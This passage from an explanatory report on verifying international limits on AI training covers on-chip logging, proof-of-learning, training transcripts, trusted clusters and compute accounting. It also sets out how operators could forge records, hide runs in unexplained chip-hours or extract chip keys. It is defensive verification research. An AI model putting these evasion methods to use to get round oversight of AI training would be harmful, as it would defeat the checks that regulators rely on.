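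A simpler log would only count operations. According to Ansari, H100s already have counters for operations, memory use and power, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, so their readings would be weak evidence if the operator were willing to tamper with them. Even an accurate counter would show how much a chip had computed without showing whether it was training a model.

*Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern inference, found no vendor that issues a complete certificate for each answer a model gives, and rated the idea "Requires R&D". The closest commercial equivalents are the signatures that Anthropic and Google attach to their models' intermediate reasoning, but these don't cover the whole path from question to answer. Baker and colleagues mention two small parts of the scheme that do exist, an open-source tool that issues a limited kind of certificate and a pilot in which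 the UK AI Security Institute used Confidential Computing to run safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined.

### Trust in the firmware and the chipmaker

An operator could try to install firmware that doesn't log. To prevent this, Shavit proposes that chips accept only firmware signed by the chipmaker, and that chipmakers sign only versions that log. Chips would also have to reject older signed versions and report which version they were running long before an inspector arrived, so that the operator couldn't update them just before an inspection. Nvidia set a partial precedent when it used firmware to limit cryptocurrency mining on some of its graphics cards, though it had to reinstate the limit in 2021.

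These measures require the verifier to trust the chipmaker. An American regulator might trust Nvidia's signature when it checks an American company. A Chinese verifier checking the same company would have to consider whether Nvidia had given the company a hidden way to turn off the logging, and an American verifier would have the same worry about Huawei's chips in China. Operators have suspicions too. Tom's Hardware reported that China's main cybersecurity regulator summoned Nvidia for questioning over its verification functions.

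Baker and colleagues outline what a verifier could do about a chipmaker it doesn't trust. The maker would disclose the design of the chip's security component. Laboratories would then take apart a random sample of chips layer by layer and scan each layer with an electron microscope to confirm that the chips match the design. This process destroys the chips. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, but a laboratory can save time by working on many copies at once. The verifier would also have to search the design for backdoors and revoke the maker's power to sign new firmware.

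Open designs would make inspection easier. Google's OpenTitan project has published one for a security component, and Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD have agreed to use another, called Caliptra. The verifier would still have to confirm that the rest of the chip actually depends on the open component.

This programme is plausible for two governments that badly want an agreement, but a regulator couldn't set it up in a year. Baker and colleagues themselves describe the scanning and design checks as challenging.

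### The record of hardware security features

Honest chipmakers also produce flawed chips. Baker and colleagues call the record of hardware security "mixed at best". In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. Phones give some reason for hope, since publicly known ways of breaking an iPhone's secure boot now work only on phones with software several years out of date.

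AI chips are harder to secure than phones in some respects. Customers pay for speed, which security measures often reduce. Security experts whom Baker and colleagues interviewed recommended reserving a region of the chip for security functions, but Nvidia's AI chips had no such region. An update can fix some firmware flaws, but fixing a hardware flaw usually means replacing the chip.

In October 2025, researchers at Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology showed that an attacker with physical access to a server could extract keys and use them to compromise Nvidia's Confidential Computing, according to SecurityWeek. Intel (2025) responded that physical attacks of this type are outside the scope of its protections. This is reasonable for a company that sells to cloud providers, which keep strangers out of their buildings, but in treaty verification the operator under suspicion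 owns the building and has physical access to the servers.

A signed log that arrives over a network is therefore weak evidence if a state is trying to cheat, so verifiers have to rely mostly on physical inspection. Shavit assumed that attacks would leave marks on the chip, but stealing a key may not, so inspectors would also have to examine the server around the chip. Baker and colleagues suggest using tamper-evident cameras between inspections. Ansari argues that verifiers should aim for tamper evidence, as nuclear inspectors do, since no hardware is completely tamper-proof.

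### Chips already in use

When Shavit wrote in 2023, companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features. Governments may be unable to add those features or even to find all the chips. A verifier can be sure of detecting only training runs larger than these chips could perform together. Smuggled chips alone now make that threshold high. If somebody gathered 100,000 H100s, roughly the number AI Frontiers estimates smugglers took to China in 2024, the chips could perform 10^24 FLOP in seven hours at typical training speed.

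Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million insecure H100s would cost $120 billion, assuming $30,000 each. At that price, replacing the whole current stock would cost about $600 billion. No government is likely to pay that for verification alone, although operators will retire many of the older chips anyway.

Shavit suggests permanently attaching an older chip to an ordinary processor that has the security features it lacks, and letting the processor manage the log. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) develops a related arrangement to prove that training on older chips protected the privacy of the people in the data. A protected area of the server's main processor holds the model and records the evidence. It sends the heavy arithmetic to the AI chip and recomputes a random part of the results to catch false ones. This shows that an untrusted chip can do useful work under supervision.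 But in a frontier run, passing the model's updates through the main processor at every step would probably be very slow.

### Jobs that have no weights to log

AI chips also run weather models and other simulations that contain no neural network, so a snapshot of a chip's memory during such a job won't match any training record. Shavit found no straightforward way for firmware to detect whether a chip is training a model.

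For now, Shavit would exempt some chips from logging. The verifier could then say only that no forbidden training took place on the chips the operator let it monitor. Even a small exemption matters, because a tenth of the example cluster's chips could exceed the draft treaty's limit within a month.

Inference is easier to handle because a chip running a finished model holds weights. The firmware can take snapshots of them in the usual way, and the operator can show which model they belong to.

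For simulations, Shavit suggests that the firmware log samples of memory and code from every job, so that the verifier can sort them later. Baker and colleagues suggest that the operator could move the simulation to ordinary processors, or that the verifier could re-run a short stretch between two saved states and compare the results. They also suggest that if the job isn't secret, as a weather simulation often won't be, the operator could let the verifier inspect it.

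Even in training jobs, the firmware has to find the weights, because different programs keep them in different parts of memory. The operator could declare where they are and let the chip log a copy of the running code, so that the verifier could check the declaration later. A stricter scheme would require a server trusted by the verifier to approve all code before it runs. That would prevent many disputes, but it would also involve the verifier in the operator's daily work, which few companies or states would accept.

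### Steps by chipmakers in 2025 and 2026

The commercial product closest to a chip log is Fleet Intelligence, software that Nvidia now requires some overseas cloud companies to use. Nvidia first presented it as an optional service for keeping data centres running smoothly. It collects each chip's power use, temperature, utilisation and errors. Once a day, or on request, it can also check that a chip's firmware is genuine and unaltered. For this check, the chip signs measurements of its own configuration, and an Nvidia server compares them with the expected values.

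Shavit's design needs an integrity check like the one in Nvidia's software to show that a chip is running approved firmware. But the approved firmware doesn't take weight snapshots, and Nvidia describes the software as collecting only "machine telemetry and state data". The software performs the integrity check on two newer generations of chip, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but not on the H100s in the example cluster.

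H100s can sign such measurements, and a separate service from Intel (2026) checks both H100s and Blackwell chips. It can check several chips together with the protected part of their server. Ansari's objection, made two months earlier, that Confidential Computing on AI chips didn't support jobs that use several chips is therefore partly out of date. But the service can confirm the state of a server and its chips, while a frontier run involves thousands of servers.

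Ansari rates both Shavit's logging and proofs of what a chip ran as needing further research. He cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had them. If chipmakers began now, enough chips would have them between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) is more optimistic about weight logging in particular. It estimates one to five years and says the method is probably worth trying on existing chips, even though their security is weaker.

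## Checking a declared training run against its records

To account for a weight snapshot, the operator has to produce the training transcript, which is the record of the whole run. As Shavit defines it, a transcript contains the settings (including the model's design and the random seed), the training data in the order the chips processed them, and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the entire model saved partway through training. Developers of large models routinely save checkpoints, so much of the transcript exists even if nobody plans to inspect it.

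With a true transcript, a verifier could check most rules about training:

- **Total computation.** Training takes roughly 6 FLOP per weight for each token, or word fragment, of data. A model with 100 billion weights and 2 trillion tokens of data therefore took about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly more than the upper limit in the 2025 draft treaty.
- **Data.** The verifier could search for forbidden material, such as code for breaking into computers.
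- **Methods.** The settings show, for example, what share of the training used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts at a task.
- **The finished model.** The last checkpoint is the model itself, so the verifier can test what it can do, including after some extra training on a dangerous task.

All of this depends on the transcript being true. The obvious test is to repeat the whole run, but Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) point out in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that a government doing this for every run would need as much computing power as all the developers combined. Practical schemes therefore repeat only a sample.

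### Re-running a few segments

In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Jia, Yaghini and colleagues designed the scheme that most later work builds on. They had two commercial problems in mind: disputes over who trained a model, and companies that outsource training to contractors they don't trust. Their method has four steps.

1. During training, the operator saves a checkpoint every k steps, where a step is one update of the weights after a batch of data. It also records the settings and which data it used in each step, then publishes the record in encrypted and signed form so that it can't change the record later.
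2. The verifier checks that the first checkpoint consists of random numbers, as a new model's weights should. In the paper's experiments, a standard statistical test could tell trained weights from random ones after about seven steps for one model and a single step for the other.
3. The verifier measures how far the weights moved between each checkpoint and the next, and picks the segments with the largest movements. Honest training moves the weights gradually, while a forger who joins two unrelated records tends to leave a jump.
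4. For each chosen segment, the verifier loads the earlier checkpoint, repeats the k steps with the recorded data, and compares its own result, W′, with the operator's next checkpoint, W. It accepts the segment if the distance between them, ‖W′ − W‖, is no more than a small tolerance, δ.

The tolerance allows for hardware noise. Chips round nearly every result, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers, so repeating the same computation can change the last digits. Jia and colleagues measured the effect on a small image-recognition model. After one repeated step, the error was about 0.001 of the distance between two independently trained models. After they repeated the whole run from the same starting point, it was 0.96 of that distance. A verifier therefore can't repeat a whole run and just compare the end results. Short segments work because each one starts from a saved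 checkpoint, which keeps the errors from building up.

Suppose the operator of the 10,000 H100s declares a month-long run of 10^25 FLOP and divides the record into 1,000 segments, and the verifier re-runs ten of them. Each segment took 10^22 FLOP, which is as large as the runs for which the draft treaty would require approval. The check therefore takes 10^23 FLOP, or 1 percent of the original run. At the pace assumed earlier, 1,000 H100s could finish it in about three days and 100 could finish it in a month. The operator also has to store the checkpoints. Each can take up terabytes for a large model, so the whole record may fill several petabytes.

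The table shows how likely the verifier is to pick at least one false segment if it chooses at random, as it would have to if the forger left no obvious jumps.

| False segments out of 1,000 | Chance of picking one with 10 re-runs | Chance with 100 re-runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% |
| 100 | 65% | Over 99.9% |
| 200 | 89% | Over 99.9% |

Ten re-runs are enough to deter an operator from inventing a large part of its record, but they are unlikely to catch a small falsehood. To have a 90 percent chance of catching at least one of ten false segments, the verifier would need to re-run about 205 segments, using a fifth as much compute as the original training.

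### An operator that knows the true record

Proof-of-learning protects against a thief who has stolen a trained model and wants to fake a training record for it. The scheme succeeds if faking the record takes at least as much computation as training the model would have.

An operator hiding a forbidden run from a treaty verifier is in a much stronger position than a forger who has to invent a training record, because it carried out the run and can alter the true record. Cost may not stop it either, since a state might gladly pay twice the price of a training run to keep the run secret. Researchers have shown that even weaker opponents could get forged records past the early schemes.

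Shavit therefore set a harder standard, which he called proof-of-training-transcript. It consists of a procedure that the operator must follow when training and reporting, and a test that the verifier applies afterwards. The test must almost always accept a true transcript. It must also reject any transcript with substantially different data or settings, even if the forger started from the true one, unless the forger used more than some enormous amount of computation. A good scheme makes forgery require as much computation as possible while the test requires little.

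The most promising part of the procedure is that the operator commits to its data and settings before training begins. The operator computes a hash of them, and the chip's firmware logs the hash. During training, the firmware takes its weight snapshots at moments the operator can't predict. To pass off a false transcript, the operator would have had to choose, before anyone knew what the weights would be, false data and settings that lead to the weights in those snapshots.

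Shavit adds two safeguards. Every run must start from weights that a public random-number generator produced from a short seed. Without this rule, an operator could report one long run as several short ones, each beginning where the last one ended, to stay under a limit on the size of a run. The verifier can also keep some of its tests secret, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with some of its ways of detecting nuclear activity. The operator then has to submit its record without knowing every test the verifier will run.

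Early commitment has no obvious equivalent for reinforcement learning, because the model generates much of its own data during training and the operator can't hash data that don't exist yet. This gap has become more important since 2023 because developers now rely on reinforcement learning to train models that reason through problems. The verifier could still re-run segments of the training if the operator had saved the data, but without the protection of having the data fixed in advance.

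Shavit defined the standard but did not give a scheme that provably meets it. Two years later, Baker and colleagues still listed detecting data and code designed to defeat checks that re-run only part of the training as an unsolved research problem.

### A cheap test for every segment

Choi and colleagues built a practical approximation, which adds two defences to segment re-running. One ties the random seed to the data:

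s = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₙ), r)

Here H is a hash function, d₁ to dₙ are the items of training data, and r is a number the operator chooses, which lets it repeat an experiment with a different seed. The seed s determines the starting weights and the order of the data. If the operator changes one character in one document, the seed changes, and so the order of the data changes completely. A false dataset would therefore produce an order that doesn't fit the checkpoints.

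To find out whether the order fits, the verifier uses the fact that a language model is temporarily better at predicting text it has just trained on. Choi and colleagues measure this memorisation as

M(d, W) = (average loss on text the model never trained on) − (loss on d)

where d is a passage, W is a checkpoint, and loss is a measure of how badly the model predicts the text. If the record is true, M is on average highest at the checkpoint immediately after the segment that contained the passage, and then fades. The verifier only has to run the model on a sample of passages, which is much cheaper than training it, so it can afford to test every segment. With a sample of 1 percent of the data, these tests cost 1.3 percent of the original training computation. Any re-running costs extra.

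In the main experiments, the researchers trained GPT-2, an older language model with 124 million weights, on about 8.8 billion tokens, saved 18 checkpoints, and then simulated various false records. Records that joined two different runs or contained invented checkpoints lacked the expected pattern. The tests could distinguish an honest segment from one in which the operator had skipped as little as 5 percent of the declared data. The memorisation effect also appeared in Pythia, a family of open models, and was clearer in the version with a billion weights than in smaller ones. The effect was weaker near the end of training, when the weights change less.

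Undeclared extra data are harder to detect because the verifier can't test a passage it doesn't know about. In the experiments, re-running a segment exposed extra data both when the researchers had added 50 percent more from the same source and when they had added 5 percent from a different one. But the verifier has to pick a segment that contains added data, and Choi and colleagues accept that a modest addition to a few segments would go undetected.

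How much this weakness matters depends on the rule. A few undeclared documents add almost nothing to a run's compute, so a verifier enforcing a FLOP limit can ignore them. But if the rule forbids certain data, such as instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous, a few documents may be enough to break it.

### Removing the hardware noise

A tolerance for noise also makes forgery easier. If repeating the training honestly gave exactly the same weights, the verifier could set the tolerance to zero and compare hashes.

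*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a way for an auditor to repeat a training run on a different type of chip and get identical weights. The trainer calculates with more digits than it needs and then rounds. Two types of chip will usually round to the same number, but occasionally a result lies so close to the rounding boundary that one rounds up and the other down. The trainer logs which way it rounded in such cases, and the auditor copies its choice. The method worked across three types of Nvidia chip for two small models, GPT-2 and an image-recognition model. The trainer took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual and the auditor 1.3 to 1.7 times.

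Identical weights also make disputes easier to settle. If the auditor's final hash differs from the trainer's, the two sides compare hashes from halfway through the run, then from halfway through whichever half contains the first difference, and so on. With 1,000 checkpoints, they find the first disputed segment in about ten comparisons, and a judge needs to re-run only that segment. But the auditor has to repeat the entire run first. The researchers also left training across many machines to future work.

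*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026), from Gensyn, a company that develops software for verifying AI training, extended exact repetition to a cluster. Its system fixes the order in which chips add numbers, the order of the data, and the source of random numbers, regardless of how many machines take part. The team used it to train a model with 1.6 billion weights on 400 billion tokens over 29.5 days on 48 H100s. Anyone can repeat any of the 80,957 steps on different hardware, including an Apple computer, and get the same result to the last bit. Based on the speeds the paper reports, the run took about 4.5 × 10^21 FLOP, a little under half the level at which the draft treaty would require approval.

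The system is about five times slower than PyTorch, the standard training software. On the same 48 chips, PyTorch reached 27 percent of peak speed and the reproducible system reached 5 percent. At that rate, a month-long frontier run would take five months, which no developer would accept unless a treaty required it. Some of the slowdown is avoidable. For example, hashing the model added about six seconds to every step, and Gensyn expects to remove nearly all of that.

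A treaty verifier could also set a looser requirement than Gensyn, which wanted members of the public to be able to check the run on whatever computer they had. If the verifier uses the same type of chip as the operator, the results need to repeat only on that type, and standard software can already provide this on a single machine. The remaining difficulty is keeping the results identical across thousands of connected chips without slowing them down much.

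*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a method that needs less computation. A program running alongside the training signs an entry for every update, containing a hash of the data and compact fingerprints of the weights before and after. Each entry depends on the one before it, so nobody can remove an entry without breaking the chain. The program also picks about 1 percent of updates at random and repeats them immediately. For a model with 2 billion weights on two chips, this made training at most 19 percent slower and used at most 11 percent more memory.

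Re-running many single updates is much more likely to expose a falsified stretch of training than re-running a few long segments. Suppose a run consists of 100,000 updates and the operator has falsified one stretch of 1,000. If the run is divided into 1,000 segments of 100 updates each, re-running ten segments chosen at random has about a 10 percent chance of hitting the false stretch. Re-running 1,000 single updates chosen at random takes the same amount of computation and is almost certain to hit it.

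The weak point is the program that signs the entries and chooses the updates. In the practical version, it runs on the trainer's own machine. Its designers deliberately made its code hard to understand, and they assume this prevents the trainer from imitating it or changing it unnoticed. That may be enough for the intended users, who are researchers certifying the results in their papers. A state with its own laboratories would have the same advantages against this program as against the secret key in a chip.

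### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust either the operator's machine or the verifier's discretion. It proves mathematically that a computation on secret inputs gave a certain result, without revealing the inputs. An operator could use one to prove that its secret data and settings produced its secret model, and the verifier could check the proof on a laptop.

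Producing such proofs takes far too long for large models. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) call a proof of the full training process "prohibitively expensive" for the kind of models now in use, and cite an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step of a small image-recognition model. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang take the opposite view in a June 2026 paper, cited by Liu and Sharma, titled *Zero Knowledge Verification for Frontier AI Training Is Possible*.

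Proofs are more practical for fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to a new purpose. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) covers a type of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. Each step took 17 to 31 seconds to prove, depending on the size of the add-on, so proving 10,000 steps would take two to four days. The final proof was about 4 megabytes, and checking it took about a fifth of a second.

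In Liang and colleagues' method, the operator proves how a finished model scores on a test, but not how it was trained. The verifier first decides what to measure, and the operator then commits to the model's weights. The verifier chooses the test passages only after that, so the operator can't adjust the model to suit them. The operator then proves the committed model's score. The proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, although these times cover only the main operations.

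Proving a model's score works better for a rule about what a model can do than for one about how much computation went into it. The score can be perplexity, the measure Altman and Brockman suggested for their limits on ability. A company could prove the perplexity of a secret model on text the verifier picked, but the proof wouldn't show how the company trained the model or whether it had a stronger one.

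### The trusted cluster

Until someone can prove with little computation that a whole training run happened as declared, verifiers will have to re-run parts of it, which means handling the operator's weights, data and code. Choi and colleagues assume that the verifier may see all of these and will keep them safe, but few operators would accept that arrangement.

Shavit's solution is a trusted cluster, a small set of chips that both sides trust, with no connection to the outside world. A check would work as follows.

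1. The operator gives the verifier hashes of the transcript and keeps the transcript itself.
2. The verifier chooses which segments to examine. It may need a few extra facts to do so, such as how far the weights moved between checkpoints.
3. The operator loads the true files into the cluster, which confirms that they match the hashes.
4. The cluster re-runs the chosen segments. It then runs programs that check whether the training obeyed the rule, for instance by adding up the FLOP or testing the finished model.
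5. The cluster reports that the operator has passed or failed, and a failure leads to an investigation. The cluster has no permanent storage, so it keeps no copy of the files.

Neither side could safely supply and guard the cluster alone. An operator could rig its own machines to report a pass every time, and a verifier could hide a device in its machines to copy the model. Shavit suggests that a third party could maintain the cluster if both sides trust one, or that the two sides could oversee it jointly. Baker and colleagues list such clusters, with physical security that satisfies both sides, among the infrastructure that still has to be built for verification.

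Two rival governments would have the same doubts about the chipmaker as they have about chips that keep their own logs, but they would have far fewer chips to examine and guard. Re-running 1 percent of a training run and applying the memorisation tests to the whole run takes about 2.3 percent of the original computation. If an operator trains continuously on 10,000 chips, a trusted cluster of about 230 chips could keep up with the checking.

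These chips have to be similar enough to the operator's to reproduce the operator's results, so Shavit proposes a separate cluster for each type of chip. Choi and colleagues suggest that if the verifier can't obtain the operator's hardware, the operator could re-run the chosen segment itself and save checkpoints more often. The verifier would then pick one of the shorter segments and repeat the request until the segment was small enough to check on its own machines.

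Limiting the output to a pass or a fail protects the model's weights well. Each answer reveals at most one bit, so even a thousand answers couldn't reconstruct billions of weights. But a single answer can still reveal a valuable fact, such as whether the training data included a particular source, so an operator would want to inspect the verifier's programs before they run on its files. That conflicts with Shavit's idea of secret tests, because an operator that has inspected a test can prepare for it. A reasonable compromise is for the operator to hand over its hashes before it sees the programs. That would preserve the surprise for one round, after which the verifier would need new tests.

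Cost could also limit how strict the checks are. The work on the trusted cluster grows in proportion to the amount of training, and operators also have to pay for storage and for pauses to save checkpoints. Shavit expects operators to accept a 1 percent overhead much more readily than a 20 percent one, and notes that very strict verification has made states less willing to comply with arms-control agreements.

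### What a verified transcript leaves open

A transcript that passes every test shows that the declared run took place, but not that the operator did nothing else. Shavit notes that if companies voluntarily published hashes of their transcripts, this would not prove that they hadn't trained other models.

Suppose the operator of the example cluster declares a run of 9 × 10^23 FLOP, just under the draft treaty's limit. It submits a true transcript, the trusted cluster re-runs as many segments as the verifier likes, and every one matches. The run would have taken 10,000 H100s about two and a half days. The verifier has no evidence of what the chips were doing for the rest of the month, and re-running more of the transcript wouldn't provide any.

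The transcript doesn't even show that the run took place on those chips, because the same data and settings would produce nearly the same weights in any data centre. A weight snapshot can tie a run to a particular chip at a particular moment. The data-fingerprinting device that Cankaya and colleagues propose could provide a second record to compare.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* includes re-running declared workloads among its measures. If the treaty's technical body decides that the available methods can't give enough assurance that chips are not doing prohibited work, the operator must switch the chips off, and inspectors or other approved methods must confirm that they stay off.

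## Accounting for all the chip-hours at a registered site

A verified transcript covers what some of a site's chips did for some of the time. To show that the chips did no other large computation, an operator can subtract the chip-hours its verified workloads used from the chip-hours the site had available. If too few are left over for a forbidden run, no forbidden run took place there. Baker and colleagues call this compute accounting. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* applies it to a developer that wants to prove it has never trained a model above some FLOP threshold. The developer would supply evidence for every workload in its data centres and show that the workloads add up to the centres' total capacity.

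The same subtraction makes transcripts harder to forge, because an operator that used registered chips for the computation a forgery requires would have to account for those chip-hours too.

Counting the available chip-hours is fairly easy. The register gives the number of chips, and electricity meters on each server's supply show when its chips were running, so the operator needn't explain hours when they were off. Cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) expects frontier AI companies to track their computing closely to control costs and plan ahead, and identifies sorting the uses into categories as the main difficulty.

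AI chips are both bulky and specialised, which makes them easier to account for than the other inputs to AI development that Baker and colleagues considered. Datasets and algorithms take up almost no space, so they are easy to hide. Electricity and water have so many other uses that a verifier would have to monitor activities unrelated to AI.

It is much harder to work out how many chip-hours a verified workload should have taken. The verifier can get the number of FLOP from the transcript, but the chip-hours also depend on how efficiently the operator used the chips.

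### Useful and repeated operations

A job's utilisation can range from below 1 percent to about 90 percent of a chip's peak speed, according to Baker and colleagues. It depends on the type of work, the hardware and the software, because chips often wait for data from memory or other chips. Large training runs commonly reach about 50 percent.

Engineers measure utilisation in two ways. Model FLOP utilisation (MFU) includes only the operations that the workload mathematically requires, each counted once. Hardware FLOP utilisation (HFU) includes every operation the chip executes, including repeats.

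Training normally involves repeating some computation. To adjust the weights, a chip first computes the model's prediction and then works backwards through the same steps, using the intermediate results again. Storing them all would take a lot of memory, so engineers often discard some and have the chip recompute them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a declared run of 10^25 FLOP for which the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. If their HFU was 60 percent, their MFU was 40 percent. Inference normally involves no recomputation, so its HFU and MFU are the same.

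A verifier can calculate the number of useful operations from a transcript, but a power meter responds to all operations, useful or not. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to compare a declared workload with what the chips did. The verifier can assume that the operator worked efficiently, estimate the total number of operations from power draw, or check that physical measurements of the chips match the declared work. All three use sensors outside the chip, so the verifier doesn't have to trust the chip's firmware.

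### Assuming that the operator worked efficiently

The simplest version needs only a count of active chip-hours and one formula:

chip-hours explained = declared FLOP / (peak FLOP per chip-hour × assumed MFU)

A site twice the size of the earlier example, with 20,000 H100s, has 14.4 million chip-hours available over 30 days. Suppose the rule requires approval for every training run above 10^24 FLOP, which is looser than the 2025 draft treaty's ban on such runs. The operator declares one approved run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and the trusted cluster confirms the transcript.

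At peak speed, an H100 performs about 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP an hour. If the verifier assumes 50 percent utilisation, each chip performs 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP an hour, and the declared run accounts for 11.1 million chip-hours, or 77 percent of the total. In the other 3.3 million chip-hours, the chips could have performed about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, six times the approval threshold. If the verifier assumes 40 percent utilisation instead, the same run accounts for 96 percent of the chip-hours, and the remainder is too small for a run that needs approval.

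| Assumed utilisation | Chip-hours explained | Share of the total | What the remainder could perform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 13.9 million | 96% | 7 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 50% | 11.1 million | 77% | 6 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 60% | 9.3 million | 64% | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 90% | 6.2 million | 43% | 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP |

The operator must have achieved at least 39 percent utilisation, or the declared run wouldn't have fitted into the month. Above that level, each extra percentage point adds about 5 × 10^23 FLOP of unexplained capacity, so an error of two points is enough to hide a run at the threshold. The last column also assumes that any hidden run used the same numerical precision as the declared one. At lower precision, the column's figures would roughly double.

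Baker and colleagues suggest choosing the assumed figure by looking at what other operators have achieved on similar workloads and clusters, or by modelling the best possible performance from the chips' specifications. They still expect significant error bars. The verifier should err on the high side, because any operator that beats the assumed figure gains chip-hours it doesn't have to account for.

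A limit on training gives an operator a reason to understate the size of its declared run, but compute accounting gives it a reason to overstate the size, because every extra FLOP it claims accounts for time that the chips could have spent on something else. The verifier therefore has to check the number of operations as well as the transcript. It can calculate the number from the model's design and the amount of data, or measure it while re-running segments. Baker and colleagues would also look for workloads that the operator has declared more than once, and for code with operations that contribute nothing to the result. They consider such code harder to detect.

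### Slow and honest, or fast and dishonest

Two operators might each own 20,000 H100s and submit the same true transcript of 2 × 10^25 FLOP for a 30-day period. The first has mediocre engineers and achieves 40 percent utilisation, so its run takes 29 days, and it spends the remaining day on tests and repairs. The second achieves 50 percent, finishes in 23 days, and secretly trains another model for nearly a week. The formula gives the same answer for both. A verifier would wrongly accuse the first operator if it assumed 50 percent utilisation, and would miss the second operator's secret training if it assumed 40 percent.

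Re-running segments of the transcript doesn't help, because it confirms the computation's results but not how quickly the operator's chips produced them. The verifier could ask each operator to repeat a segment on its own cluster while an inspector timed it, but the dishonest operator could run it slowly.

The problem is worse for inference. A company that wants its chatbot to answer quickly may process only a few requests at a time and leave much of each chip's capacity unused. If it achieves 10 percent utilisation and the verifier assumes 50 percent, its declared work accounts for only a fifth of its chip-hours. Some methods that make transcripts easier to check also lower utilisation. Gensyn's reproducible training software reached only 5 percent of peak speed, so if the verifier assumed 50 percent, an honest run would account for only a tenth of its chip-hours.

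Baker and colleagues propose several remedies for such false alarms. The verifier can use the best utilisation that operators achieve in practice for each type of workload, rather than a theoretical maximum. It can also help slower operators reach that level, perhaps for a fee, since better efficiency would lower their power bills. In the example, reaching 50 percent would shorten the honest operator's run by six days. But between rival states, such help would mean giving engineering know-how to a competitor. They acknowledge this political drawback, though they think the fee would reduce it and that there is little know-how to give away when 50 percent is already common in training.

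Weight snapshots could also distinguish the two operators, if their chips kept trustworthy logs. About 23 percent of the second operator's chip-hours would belong to the secret run, so ten snapshots from randomly chosen chips at random times would have about a 93 percent chance of including at least one from that run. All ten of the first operator's snapshots would match its transcript, unless one came from the day of tests.

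If the evidence remains ambiguous, Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier respond in stages. It would first ask for an explanation, then examine more of the site's chips and workloads, and then ask for more intrusive access than the agreement normally allows. In an extreme case, it could demand that the operator switch off some or all of its clusters during the investigation. Baker and colleagues compare this to how the International Atomic Energy Agency may respond to an ambiguous finding by taking a new inventory of a whole nuclear facility. Such investigations are expensive for everyone, so operators would have a reason to keep clear records.

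### Estimating operations from power draw

A verifier that could measure the total number of operations wouldn't need to guess how efficient the operator was. The slow operator's chips performed about 2 × 10^25 useful operations during the month and the fast operator's about 2.6 × 10^25, even though both sets of chips were on throughout. Since every operation uses energy, the second version of compute accounting estimates the total from power draw:

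total operations = energy used × operations per unit of energy

The verifier then compares the total with

operations explained = declared FLOP × (HFU / MFU)

The ratio HFU / MFU allows for recomputation but adds a source of error. Suppose the meters record 3 × 10^25 operations and the operator has declared 2 × 10^25. If the verifier accepts a ratio of 1.5, the declared run accounts for all the operations. If it accepts only a ratio of 1, 10^25 operations are unexplained, which is ten times the threshold. An operator that could train with little recomputation could use the allowance from a generous ratio for other work.

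Baker and colleagues' remedy is to agree on a maximum ratio in advance and forbid operators to exceed it. A maximum of 1 would leave no allowance to exploit, but it would ban recomputation and make training considerably less efficient. It would also conflict with the first version's assumption that operators train as efficiently as they can.

The other difficulty is that the energy an operation takes varies with the numerical precision, the numbers involved, and the chip's voltage. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured this on Nvidia's A100, the generation before the H100, and found that the most expensive operations used about 25 times as much energy as the cheapest. They then calculated how much hidden computation a perfect power meter would fail to rule out, as a share of what the machine could do at full speed.

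| What the verifier has | Hidden computation it can't rule out, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|
| Power readings and the precision of the declared work | Between 0.41 and 1.16 |
| The same, plus a re-run of the declared work under known operating conditions | Up to 0.34 |
| The same, plus restrictive assumptions about the hidden work and the chip's idle power | Up to 0.059 |

In the first row, 0.41 is what the researchers managed to hide in an experiment, and 1.16 is the theoretical worst case. The worst case exceeds 1 because hidden work might use a lower precision, at which the chip performs more operations a second. The figure of 0.34 requires the verifier to know the chip's clock speed, and Kimpson and colleagues found no method that could establish this today. If the verifier doesn't know the clock speed, re-running the declared work helps very little, and the bound stays at about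 1. The lowest figure depends partly on assuming that the hidden work, which a verifier can't observe, resembles the AI computations the researchers measured.

At the example site, full capacity for the month is about 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Even 0.059 of that is about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the threshold, and 0.41 of it is as large as the whole declared run. These conversions are rough because the study tested single A100s and read their energy use from the chips' own sensors. It didn't test a whole facility, where the verifier would also have to allow for cooling and other equipment. As things stand, a verifier using a power meter this way could detect a gross mismatch between declared and actual work, but couldn't enforce a threshold of 10^24 FLOP at a site of this size.

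### Matching the physical signature of each workload

In the third version, the verifier again counts chip-hours, but accepts only those in which the chips behaved as expected for the declared workload. The evidence, called a physical signature, might be the pattern of power draw over time or the rate at which data enter and leave the servers. A slow, honest run would have the signature of a slow run for 29 days. The fast operator's signature might change on day 23, when the secret run began.

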